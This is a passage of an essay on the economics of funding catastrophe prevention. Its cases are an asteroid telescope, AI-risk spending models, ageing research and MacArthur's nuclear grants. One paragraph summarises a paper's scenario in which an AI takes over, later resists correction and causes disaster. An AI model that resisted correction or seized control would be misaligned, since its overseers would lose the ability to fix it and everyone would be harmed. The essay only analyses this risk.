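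People also give because they enjoy giving, a motive the economist James Andreoni called warm glow. Donors with this motive want to contribute personally, so their donations should fall by much less than a dollar for each dollar the government adds. How much they give should also depend less on how much good each dollar does. They would probably rather fund something that feels rewarding, such as a hospital wing with their name on it, than slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that is unlikely to happen.

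Sentinel fits both accounts fairly well. The 2005 law gave donors a reason to expect that taxpayers would eventually pay for a telescope, and taxpayers are now paying for one, NEO Surveyor. Its earliest launch date is almost eleven years after Sentinel's planned launch. Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid causing mass casualties somewhere on Earth at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which makes the chance about 1 in 1,900 over the delay. The warm-glow account fits because donors can take their friends to see a museum building they funded, but not a telescope in an orbit near that of Venus.

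It is hard to tell how much either motive mattered. B612's donations after August 2015 would be hard to interpret because NASA made two relevant decisions within weeks of each other. It withdrew its help from Sentinel in August, and in September it shortlisted NEOCam, a rival infrared telescope from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as one of five proposals for further study. Donors could have been responding to the private telescope's loss of official support or to the better chance of a public one.

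Some scientists thought the private campaign was crowding out public money. Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, told Nature that "the promise of something for free" had kept NASA from making a critical investment. His team was competing for the job, so he wasn't neutral, but the timing of the shortlist fits his claim. But the NEOCam team had proposed its telescope in 2006 and 2010, before Sentinel existed, and didn't get it built, so NASA evidently had other reasons for saying no. If Sykes was even partly right, announcing a private project without the money to finish it can do harm, and donors who wanted a telescope might have achieved more by paying people to lobby Congress.

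### Jones's model of what society should spend

Chevalier wrote about asteroids in reply to Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has tried to calculate how much the United States should spend on the existential risk from AI. Jones begins with Covid-19. The country gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk. In the published book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

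A draft from March 2025 gives the model in full. Society has an income y, and splits it between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If people survive, they go on to enjoy a future worth V, which β discounts because it comes later. Society should keep adding to its safety budget until another dollar would do equal good in either use:

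u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of a little more consumption now. On the right is the amount by which a little more spending lowers the risk, multiplied by what survival is worth. This is the first-order condition, and Jones rearranges it into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones tries values he considers low: 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, which is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety. If any of the three values is close to zero, the share is too.

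For the full model's baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. With these numbers, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, leaving a risk of 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With the baseline values, for example, the best share drops to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the spending is only a fifth as effective. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average share rose to 20.7% and the proportion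 of zeros fell to 13%.

### A problem with the units

The model's high percentages depend on a mismatch in its units. The draft includes ten years of spending when it calculates the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. Income in the model covers a ten-year period, whereas the 180 is measured in single years of consumption.

The baseline answer, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at Jones's valuation of $10 million per life. People would therefore pay about four times what the safety is worth to them. Spending less would still cost more than it is worth, because even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

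Jones's opening calculation avoids this mistake by spreading the $100,000 over 20 years. Neither of the two published discussions of the paper mentions the mistake. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* gives the baseline spending as 16% of $86,000, which is one year's payment out of the ten.

With ten-year periods, matching the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Society should then spend nothing in the baseline case, as in Jones's own example with a risk of 0.1%. By a rough recalculation, the same is true of more than three-quarters of the simulations, instead of a third. Society should spend something only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5% it should spend 8.3% of GDP a year, which is Jones's answer for a risk of 0.5%, and at 10% it should spend 15.8%.

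The case for very large budgets still holds for people who think the risk is high. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But a 1% risk is not enough under the baseline assumptions. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action. For that to follow from the corrected model, spending a year's GDP would have to remove about four-fifths of the removable risk rather than half.

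### When extra wealth stops mattering

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, derives its high figures differently, so the problem with Jones's units does not affect it. Jones treats extinction as a single event at the end of the period. Growiec and Prettner also allow for an AI that takes over with good goals and causes a disaster later, because its goals no longer fit the circumstances and it resists correction. If each step toward disaster has a 50% chance of happening, the total probability of doom is about 19%.

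The paper's planner must decide how much danger to accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose, for simplicity, that people consume ten times what they need to survive, and that without AI they always will. On one of the paper's scales, the value of consuming C times subsistence is 1 − 1/C, so life today scores 0.9 and infinite consumption would score 1. A planner using this scale would not accept more than a 10% risk of extinction, however much AI might produce.

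If the value of consumption is instead its logarithm, which has no upper limit, a thousandfold rise in consumption would multiply the score by four, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 75%. Growiec and Prettner prefer scales with a limit because most estimates of how individuals treat risk support this choice, but they warn that those estimates may not apply to the survival of humanity. They also find that the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer even without a limit.

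In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the broader argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

### What a dollar of safety spending buys

The main objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys. Growiec and Prettner's planner pays to remove the risk completely, and Jones assumes a value for effectiveness rather than estimating one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of a thousand) pointed out that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI accuse one another of increasing it. If they are sometimes right, some of the spending makes the risk worse, which Jones's model doesn't allow for.

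Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, raises much the same difficulty as Gan, which is that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A telescope is much easier to assess. Engineers can estimate how many asteroids it will find, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepted part of the objection, noting that the simple $100,000 calculation ignores effectiveness, but he still said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP. Using the values in the telescope example, $100 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 34,000. Jones assumes less than half that effect in his baseline, but he also assumes that the first $100 billion achieves hardly more per dollar than the next trillion.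 In a field with so little money, the best early projects could plausibly achieve much more per dollar.

A smaller budget can be justified by a smaller reduction in risk. The $1.85 billion that AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026 would be worth it to Americans if it cut the risk by only 1 in 1.8 million. Someone who doubts every percentage in Jones's simulations could still believe that the money would achieve this. It would be harder to believe if the field's projects often backfired, and no calculation of the value of life can show whether they do.

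Even if the spending is worth it for the country, someone has to pay for it. Jones says AI companies do not bear the risks they impose on everybody else, and each can tell itself that slowing down would only let its rivals go ahead. Chevalier expects a similar problem between countries. Some could leave safety research to others, and if the United States restricted its own AI companies, poorer countries might push ahead for the economic benefits. Jones has suggested taxing the chips that AI runs on to fund safety research without relying on donors.

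## Life extension: where the donor could benefit in person

A treatment for ageing could add years to the life of the person who funded the research, whereas an asteroid telescope protects its donors no better than anyone else. If free riding fully explained why large fortunes are not directed toward existential-risk reduction, the rich should long have been funding ageing research generously.

Around 2010, advocates of life-extension research complained that the rich were not funding it. *Wealth Does Not Grant Vision*, a December 2010 post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longevity science, tried to calm them by arguing that the rich grew up in the same society as everyone else. Most people, it argued, don't believe that near-term progress is possible, dislike thinking about death, and expect their lives to follow the same course as their grandparents'. The post cited Bill Gates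 as a billionaire who seemed ordinary in this respect.

A commenter, Paul, replied that this could not explain Sergey Brin. Paul described the Google co-founder as sympathetic to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Brin could easily have covered the $100 million a year that the SENS Foundation, a charity for research on repairing the damage of ageing, hoped to raise, but to Paul's knowledge he had funded nothing in the field. Paul guessed that the charity's plan to give away its results without patenting them put rich people off, or that they were already funding research in secret.

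At about the same time, the charity's chief scientist, de Grey, gave two other reasons in *Why Aren't More WEALTHY PEOPLE Funding Aging Research?* The first was that wealthy people believed ageing couldn't be treated. The second was that most researchers hoped to slow ageing with treatments that would have to begin early in life, so anyone rich enough to fund the work was probably too old to benefit from it. De Grey wanted to repair damage in people who were already middle-aged, which would give donors a selfish reason to pay. His argument was partly a sales pitch for his own charity, but it also implied that more money should arrive once repair began to look feasible.

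### Ellison's gifts

Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, was already giving a good deal. He had set up the Ellison Medical Foundation in 1997, and it became the largest private funder of ageing research in the United States. By the end of 2013 it had awarded nearly $430 million, perhaps 80% to 90% of it to researchers on ageing, according to a newspaper report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Ellison Medical Foundation to Cease Funding Aging Research* (2013). The magazine that published de Grey's article put Ellison's fortune at $39.5 billion, so the grants came to about 1.1% of it over some 15 years, or 0.07% a year.

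Ellison was probably not trying to extend his own life. The magazine attributed the foundation to his interest in science and an aversion to mortality, and noted that cancer had killed his adoptive mother and an Oracle co-founder. According to Fight Aging!, he cared about molecular biology, and ageing happened to be a good place to study it. The grants fit that account better because they paid for basic research with no treatment in prospect.

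Ellison never endowed the foundation. He decided each year how much to give it, so the field's largest private source of money depended on his continued interest. In 2013, when he was 69, the foundation stopped making new grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No. 26* (2014) reported that Ellison had renamed it, broadened its mission beyond medicine and declined to say why. In 2016 he gave $200 million for a new medical centre in California focused on cancer, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. That was nearly half of what his foundation had awarded in all its years of funding research.

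### The money since 2013

Google founded the company Calico in 2013 with Arthur Levinson, the former head of the biotech company Genentech, and some researchers hoped it would draw other funders into the field. Its main partner was the drug company AbbVie. Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs* reports that starting the joint work cost up to $1.5 billion and that each partner committed another $500 million in 2018 and again in 2021. That totals up to $3.5 billion, eight times Ellison's grants, but the money belonged to the two companies' shareholders, so Brin paid only through his stake in Google.

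The partnership has produced little so far. Its central drug failed to slow the nerve disease ALS in a trial whose results came out in early 2025, and AbbVie withdrew from the partnership that November. Calico continues with more than 20 early-stage programmes. Its most prominent remaining drug, for an inherited kidney disease, is now in a mid-stage trial (Calico, 2025).

Most of the personal money came later and went into partial reprogramming. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka and a colleague found that four proteins could turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming briefly switches on the genes for some of these proteins, in the hope that an old nerve cell, for example, will become a younger nerve cell rather than a stem cell. If the cell reverts too far, it can stop working properly or become cancerous. In 2016 a group led by Juan Carlos Izpisúa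 Belmonte reported that the method lengthened the lives of mice with a disease that speeds up ageing.

Four years later Yuri Milner, an internet entrepreneur, invited researchers to California to discuss the method. Scientific American's *This method to reverse cellular aging is about to be tested* describes how the meeting led to Altos Labs, which launched in 2022 with $3 billion from Milner and others, a record for a biotech start-up. Jeff Bezos was reportedly an early backer (Fortune, 2026), but neither his share nor Milner's is public.

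Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences and $375 million into a nuclear fusion company. Altman said the two investments took more or less all of his liquid wealth (Fortune, 2023). Brian Armstrong sold 2% of his stake in Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange he runs, to help start NewLimit with $110 million (Roberts, 2023, *Coinbase founder Brian Armstrong raises $40 million for NewLimit*).

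Gifts to charities look small beside these investments. SENS Research Foundation's *SENSible Question* lists Peter Thiel, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and several other wealthy technologists among the charity's major donors, but gives no amounts. Swartz reports in the New York Post that Thiel gave $1 million to the Methuselah Foundation, another longevity charity. He has also invested in nearly a dozen longevity companies, according to VnExpress' *Billionaires vs. time*.

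| Recipient | Sum | Form | Compared with the fortune behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison Medical Foundation | $430 million | Gifts over about 15 years | 1.1% of Ellison's $39.5 billion |
| Calico | Up to $3.5 billion | Corporate spending | No single fortune |
| Altos Labs | $3 billion | Investment | Backers' shares undisclosed |
| Retro Biosciences | $180 million from Altman | Investment | 8% of Altman's later $2.2 billion |
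| NewLimit | $110 million at the start | Investment | About 2% of Armstrong's Coinbase shares |
| Methuselah Foundation | $1 million from Thiel | Gift | At most 0.1% of any billionaire's wealth |

The Hevolution Foundation, a nonprofit in Riyadh, does not fit this table because it combines grants with investments and has no single personal fortune behind it. Arab News' *Nonprofit organization in Riyadh funnels billions into extending healthy human lifespan* (2024) reported that the foundation had committed over $400 million by June 2024. The billions in the headline are Saudi riyals. That commitment is nearly as much as Ellison's foundation awarded in total.

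Totals for the sector are larger and less reliable. *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025), from the trade publisher Longevity.Technology, reports $8.49 billion of investment in 2024, up from $3.82 billion in 2023. The publisher's *Longevity biotech investment 2026* (2026) reports about $5.72 billion for 2025 and $3.74 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including about $1.5 billion from one unusual deal. Longevity.Technology sells and promotes this data. The number of deals also falls from 331 in 2024 to about 170 in 2025, so the totals for those two years may not be comparable.

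Such lists can also include money that companies have not yet received. In January 2025, Retro said it was raising $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the longevity market* counts the full billion as raised in that quarter. Sixteen months later, Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026) announced only the "initial close" of a round, at a valuation of $1.8 billion, and did not give the amount raised.

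Even at $5.72 billion, the sector took in about ten times what AI-safety philanthropists gave in 2025. But most of the money came from venture funds, drug companies and the stock market. A Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Quartz's *In the longevity industry, the goal isn't just measuring your body* found that Silicon Valley's billionaires had put more than $5 billion into longevity start-ups over 25 years, or roughly $200 million a year.

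### Why companies and not charities

Paul's guess about patents has held up well. Investors in a company that owns a drug patent share the profit from selling the drug, while a donor to a charity gets no share of anything the researchers discover. NewLimit's valuation more than tripled in a year to $3.1 billion when it raised $435 million in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). An investor who expected that rise could have bought shares without any wish to live to 120, so when rich people invest in life extension, it is weaker evidence that they want longer lives than a gift would be.

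A company can also add investors' money to its founder's. After the first $110 million, NewLimit raised $40 million in 2023, $130 million in 2025 and then the $435 million. These later rounds total $605 million, five and a half times the original sum. Charities do something similar with matching grants, but they can't sell shares.

A founder with a large stake in a company also has control. Ellison said that writing the cheque was not enough and that a philanthropist had to spend time with projects to make sure of results. A founder can do this by right, and can replace managers who fail. Armstrong told Roberts that revenue is eventually a "truth serum" for start-ups. He compared NewLimit to SpaceX, which aims to reach Mars but launches satellites in the meantime.

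Companies also had an advantage in hiring. Judith Campisi, a leading researcher on ageing whom Ellison's foundation supported, said around 2011 that the climate for research funding was the worst she had ever seen. Scientists who struggled to get grants had good reason to join a company that could pay for their laboratory and give them shares. Izpisúa Belmonte left a research institute to help found Altos.

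The preference for companies leaves gaps in research funding. Rapamycin, which some researchers think may slow ageing, is a generic drug, so a company that paid for a large trial could not stop competitors from selling it. A group of technology investors made a joint donation to expand a trial of rapamycin in dogs, as SENS Research Foundation notes.

Measures of ageing have a similar problem. Without an accepted test of how fast someone is ageing, researchers may have to wait decades to learn whether a drug lengthens life. Most companies avoid the wait by treating a particular disease. A good test would help every company in the field, including those that had not paid to develop it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The Buck Institute, a Californian centre for research on ageing, says Hevolution has given it $21 million for a programme that includes the search for such measures.

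Rinesi is harsher, arguing that the very rich invest "little and badly" in longevity. He says they favour supplements and diets with little potential benefit, or basic research that is far from any use, and neglect the few practical options that someone could properly test now, though he does not name these options. He also admits that the rich can keep their funding private, which makes it hard to know what they support. Ellison's foundation, by contrast, complained that basic biology was getting too little money, though it was talking mostly about government funding.

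### What the donor gets for the money

Suppose the owner of the $10 billion fortune in the telescope example would pay all of it for 30 more healthy years, just as Paul said he would pay every penny he had. Spending $100 million on research would then be worthwhile if it raised the owner's chance of getting those years by one percentage point. This is the same threshold per dollar as for extinction, where a selfish owner needed ten percentage points to justify $1 billion. Longevity research is therefore the better choice for a selfish owner only if a single donor can improve the odds more there than with extinction risk.

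One person's donation might speed up a life-extension treatment, because $100 million can start an entire company. But a billionaire can still free ride on other people's funding. If Altos finds a treatment, someone who never funded it can buy the treatment along with everyone else, and as SENS Research Foundation points out, investors have every reason to sell as widely as possible. A donor personally gains only earlier access, which matters a lot to someone who is 80 and less to someone who is 40.

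Some people do pay for access to experimental therapies that non-payers don't get. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes trips organised by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, on which clients pay $70,000 each to meet scientists, invest in their therapies and secure them for personal use.

Cryonics is the purest case of a personal benefit, because freezing one body does nothing for anyone else and so nobody can free ride on it. It costs from tens of thousands of dollars to a little over $200,000, and only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up. For the owner of the $10 billion fortune, $200,000 is 0.002% of the total. If the owner valued revival as much as the whole fortune, a 1 in 50,000 chance of it would justify the purchase. Investors also show little interest. Tomorrow.Bio, a cryonics company, raised $5.5 million in 2025, about an eightieth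 of NewLimit's latest round.

Neither the price nor free riding can explain this. Some wealthy people may have signed up privately, but most of the rest have probably never thought about it seriously. A 1 in 50,000 chance of revival is a very low threshold, and it's hard to believe that so many people have considered the odds and found them lower. Those who did consider it and declined may place little value on waking up alone in an unknown century, or dread what their families and the newspapers would say. Their main reason is probably disbelief, since no one has ever revived a frozen human being and Rinesi is far from alone in calling the idea implausible.

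### Disbelief, delay and embarrassment

The timing of investment in ageing research supports the explanation that rich people held back because they doubted it would work. De Grey predicted that money would come when repair looked feasible, and the largest investments came a few years after the mouse experiments. Those investments also went to methods meant to rejuvenate cells that are already old, which could help a donor in middle age. NFX, a venture capital firm that wants more people to invest in the field, likewise says that the rich hold back because they do not think ageing is solvable, and because people have been selling them snake oil throughout history.

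The boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies may also explain the timing. Altman, Armstrong and Milner all invested between 2020 and 2022, when the boom gave founders more to spend. Longevity.Technology calls 2021 the sector's biggest year. The mouse results may have influenced where founders put this money, but not how much they had to invest.

The sceptics could still be right. In January 2026 American regulators cleared the first human trial of partial reprogramming. Life Biosciences, the company running it, had fewer than 20 staff and raised $80 million in April (Sami, 2026, *With $80M series D, Life Biosciences advances epigenetic reprogramming*). It plans to treat one eye in each of up to 18 people with damaged optic nerves, and the trial is designed to test only safety. Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard researcher who attended Milner's meeting, told Scientific American that he saw huge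 potential but no strong evidence yet that the method will be useful.

The better-funded companies are further behind with reprogramming. Altos has hired a chief medical officer, a sign that human studies may be near, according to Longevity.Technology's *Is Altos Labs gearing up for clinical trials?* Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (2026) suspects some pressure behind the scenes to show results. NewLimit plans its first trial for 2027, according to Rehfeldt's *NewLimit Raises $435M for Age-Reversing Medicine* (2026). Retro has a drug in an early trial, but it is meant to restart the process by which cells clear out worn parts, rather than reprogram them. As of 2026, there was no proof that any of this work lengthens human life.

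The long wait for a treatment gives older people another reason not to fund this research. Two researchers proposed partial reprogramming in 2010, and the first human trial came 16 years later. A donor who was Ellison's age in 2013 would have been about 82 before anyone tested the method on a person, and an approved treatment for ageing in general could be decades further off. Altman invested in his thirties, but Milner and Bezos were nearer 60 when they did, so the wait does not deter all older people.

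Embarrassment seems to affect what funders say more than what they pay for. In 2008 Aron thought the wealthy would find a quest for eternal life laughably selfish, and Armstrong was careful to tell Roberts that NewLimit's goal was "health span" and not "life span". But Retro says openly that it wants to add ten years to healthy human life, and it has found investors. A list of deals does not show the people who decided not to invest at all because they feared ridicule.

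Acceptance of death is the hardest explanation to test, because someone who has made peace with dying behaves just like someone who thinks the research is hopeless. A successful trial would distinguish them, since only the person who had doubted the research should then start donating.

Self-interest has clearly moved some people, and Altman's 8% is a serious commitment. Yet Silicon Valley's billionaires invested an average of only about $200 million a year in a field that might save their own lives. AI-safety funders expect to give about nine times as much in 2026, to a cause that gives donors no benefit that everyone else doesn't also get. The comparison is rough, since it sets one group's 25-year average against a single year of giving that rests heavily on a few fortunes. But if a lack of personal benefit were what held the rich back, longevity research should be getting far more money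 than AI safety. Of nearly 3,800 billionaires, a few dozen at most are known to back longevity research, though all of them have a personal stake in it.

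## The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear risk

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago institution built on an insurance fortune, funded work to prevent nuclear war for about 40 years. In February 2021 it announced that it would stop. Nobody can test such grants the way a company tests a new drug, by giving it to some patients and not others and comparing the results. If no war comes, the grants may have helped, or war might have been avoided without them.

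Several of the usual explanations don't fit MacArthur. It believed the danger was real, and its account of the programme still describes nuclear war as an existential threat. Its money was already set aside for charity, so nobody could have kept it for themselves. The foundation could also afford to continue. Krepon pointed out in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that its assets had grown with the stock market.

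### Four decades of grants

MacArthur entered the field in the early 1980s at the urging of board member Jerry Wiesner, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. Benedict, Platz and Schlater recount in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that the first grants went largely to fellowships for young researchers. Wiesner hoped they would ask established scholars "rude questions".

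Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's programme from 1991 to 2005, counts among its biggest successes the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States paid to dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. MacArthur had funded scholars who argued that rival countries could make themselves safer by working together, including Ash Carter and Bill Perry, both later defence secretaries. It also helped pay for meetings at which members of Congress discussed international security. At one of these, experts with MacArthur grants talked to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who went on to secure the money for the dismantling.

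The grants may well have mattered, but it's hard to say how much. Benedict dates the meeting to around 1992, but Congress passed the first version of the law in late 1991, so either her date is slightly off or the meeting shaped a programme that already existed. The Soviet Union was also collapsing, which gave the senators a strong reason to act whatever they had read. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes Mitchel Wallerstein, then a MacArthur vice-president, raising a similar doubt about the end of the Cold War. He remarked that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact".

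The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's nuclear grants at $460 million over three decades, followed by $100 million from 2015 to 2020 and a final $30 million. If the $460 million doesn't include the $100 million, the total is about $590 million.

### A goal with a deadline

The $100 million funded a Big Bet, MacArthur's term for a time-limited programme meant to transform one problem. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that nuclear weapons need, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. Its milestones were a stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, agreements and habits by which countries limit these weapons) by 2025 and a negotiated agreement between governments on the materials by 2030.

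MacArthur hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to follow the programme from 2017. Its evaluators interviewed grantees and officials, surveyed other funders, and analysed what members of Congress said about nuclear issues and how they acted on them. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, covered 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. The steps in MacArthur's plan had turned out like this:

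| What MacArthur hoped for | What the evaluators found by mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Credible policy proposals | A "deep reservoir" of them |
| Officials who know about the proposals and care | Senior staff in Congress and the administration had seen them, but few members of Congress were engaged |
| Policy changes in single countries | Four examples, in the United States, Japan and Finland |
| A stable nuclear regime by 2025 | A regime considerably weaker than at the start |
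| A global agreement by 2030 | Stalled talks on a treaty to end production |

The evidence gets weaker with each row. An evaluator can count papers and ask officials whether they read them. The four policy changes were also real, and included the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and research money for running submarines on uranium less suited to weapons. Neither the number of nuclear weapons in the world nor the number of countries holding them had increased, but Gienapp and colleagues found it hard to connect these larger outcomes to MacArthur's grants.

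The evaluators concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" from the work to the 2025 milestone unless both the political situation and the strategy changed. They suggested that outside conditions might have been too hostile, their data too poor to reveal the effect, or the plan incomplete, but they could not determine which. MacArthur later expressed more confidence than the evaluators had, saying that its grantees had "a significant impact" on reducing nuclear risk.

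What a donor ultimately wants to know isn't in the table at all, namely whether a nuclear war became less likely.

### The exit

Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, prepared grantees for the news in early 2021 with *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. They praised the grantees' "deep and critical impact" but added that success depended on the right political conditions. Under Donald Trump, the United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and two arms-control treaties. They welcomed Joe Biden's election but wrote that it probably came too late for the Big Bet's timetable.

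The three staff members had already lost the argument for continuing, or perhaps never made it. The MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* dates the decision to leave to the end of 2020. The foundation announced it publicly in February 2021, although some later accounts place the announcement in the summer, when Politico reported it. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the three staff members explained that they saw no clear path for the programme to reach its goals within its timeframe.

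MacArthur withdrew gradually. Its final $30 million included $12.8 million in flexible support for ten established organisations. Smaller sums went to bringing new people into the field, to research questioning nuclear deterrence, and to work on the security risks of building more nuclear power stations. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists the last 14 grants, worth over $6 million, which the foundation announced in August 2022. The programme closed in 2024.

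Krepon, whose think tank, the Stimson Center, had received MacArthur money, was furious. He accused the foundation of betting on an end to the production of weapons material, then leaving because production continued. He complained that it then planned to spend on homelessness, a problem that would also persist. Wallerstein, who had left the foundation by then, replied that he was "shocked and saddened".

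### What years of peace can prove

Krepon proposed a different test. He thought avoiding the worst takes considerable effort every year, and that each year it is avoided counts as a success for the grantmakers. But a peaceful year would count as a success even if every grant had been useless, and only a war would count as a failure.

A donor can learn little about whether a programme works from a few years without nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and a programme lowers it to 0.9%, which would be a huge achievement. Over six years, the length of the Big Bet, the chance of avoiding nuclear war rises from 94.1% to 94.7%. A donor who began 50% confident that the programme worked should be about 50.2% confident after six years without a nuclear war. Reaching odds of ten to one on this evidence alone would take about 2,300 years without one.

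A much smaller effect would justify the money. If a nuclear war would kill half of all Americans, then at the usual value of $10 million per life, preventing it is worth $1.7 quadrillion. The Big Bet's $100.8 million would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of war by 1 in 17 million. The programme could therefore have been worth far more than it cost, or nothing, and no evaluator could have told which by observing whether a war occurred.

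That argument is awkward for its proponents because it would excuse almost any grant labeled "nuclear". A board can reasonably want some sign of progress before it spends another $100 million. Even people in the field can be modest about what they can show. N Square, a group that tries to bring new methods to nuclear policy, says in its report *After Eight* that it lacks the expertise needed for any "directly attributable impact" on proliferation or disarmament.

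### Was MacArthur right to leave?

MacArthur chose milestones that anyone could observe, rather than asking grantees to prove that they had prevented a war, and the programme was plainly not on course to reach them. The evaluators doubted that the existing mix of grants could even stop further decline. Private donors also faced governments with vastly more money and the power to abandon a treaty. There was therefore real evidence for concluding that the next $100 million would do more good elsewhere.

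But the milestones were badly suited to the work MacArthur was funding by then. After Trump's election, MacArthur shifted grants toward protecting existing agreements without significantly changing the outcomes it expected. It was paying grantees to slow a decline but judging them by whether conditions improved. The evaluators called gains of this kind "palliative", such as keeping unofficial talks going while official relations collapsed. Chang and colleagues wrote that the Trump administration's actions had made it "impossible to reduce nuclear risk". But if the grantees slowed the decline, they reduced the risk compared with what it would otherwise have been.

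The short deadline was also a problem. Policy work of this kind may produce little for years and then matter a lot when a government suddenly wants ideas, as Benedict believes happened with Nunn and Lugar. If such openings came at random, once every 15 years on average, a six-year programme would miss out about two-thirds of the time. In the month of MacArthur's announcement, the United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, by five years. The evaluators had listed its possible expiry among the threats to the regime. The extension shows how quickly political conditions could change, though not that MacArthur's grantees achieved anything.

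On balance, the evaluation gave MacArthur good reason to drop the Big Bet but rather weak reason to leave the nuclear field altogether. The foundation warns in its summary of the findings that the evaluators did not assess the wider nuclear field or the grantees' work in general, and that applying the results more broadly is "a misuse of this report".

Measurement probably wasn't the only reason for the withdrawal. Krepon blamed changing fashions and new leadership. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* describes the foundation closing four such programmes within a few years, so the nuclear work might have ended eventually even with a favourable evaluation. The review does seem to have brought the closure forward, since the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) notes that the programme closed earlier than planned.

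A foundation like MacArthur may be under more pressure to show results than a living billionaire is. MacArthur's staff had to defend the programme to a board with evidence of results, which is very hard to get in work on nuclear risk. By contrast, Larry Ellison could stop funding research on ageing without telling anyone why.

### The field without its largest funder

Foundations had been leaving international security for decades before MacArthur withdrew. Persbo and Seyle cite Wallerstein's count of 75 foundations making grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Hewlett Foundation's nuclear programme ran for seven years and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

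Private funding for nuclear security was already small when MacArthur left. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts the total at about $47 million a year, roughly a twelfth of what AI-safety philanthropists gave in 2025. MacArthur provided about $15 million of that, or a third. People in the field have also quoted a share of 45%, possibly because they count different years or recipients.

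The yearly totals vary widely. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, cites a funding database that shows $83.7 million in 2018, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur was still paying out grants in 2021, so its exit can't explain most of that fall. Funders report their own grants to the database, and some of the drop may reflect late reports.

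Toma expected the exit to cost the field only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year. She was much more worried about losing experienced people, and about small organisations that had few other large funders. John Tierney, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" in July 2021 about losing a funder of more than two decades.

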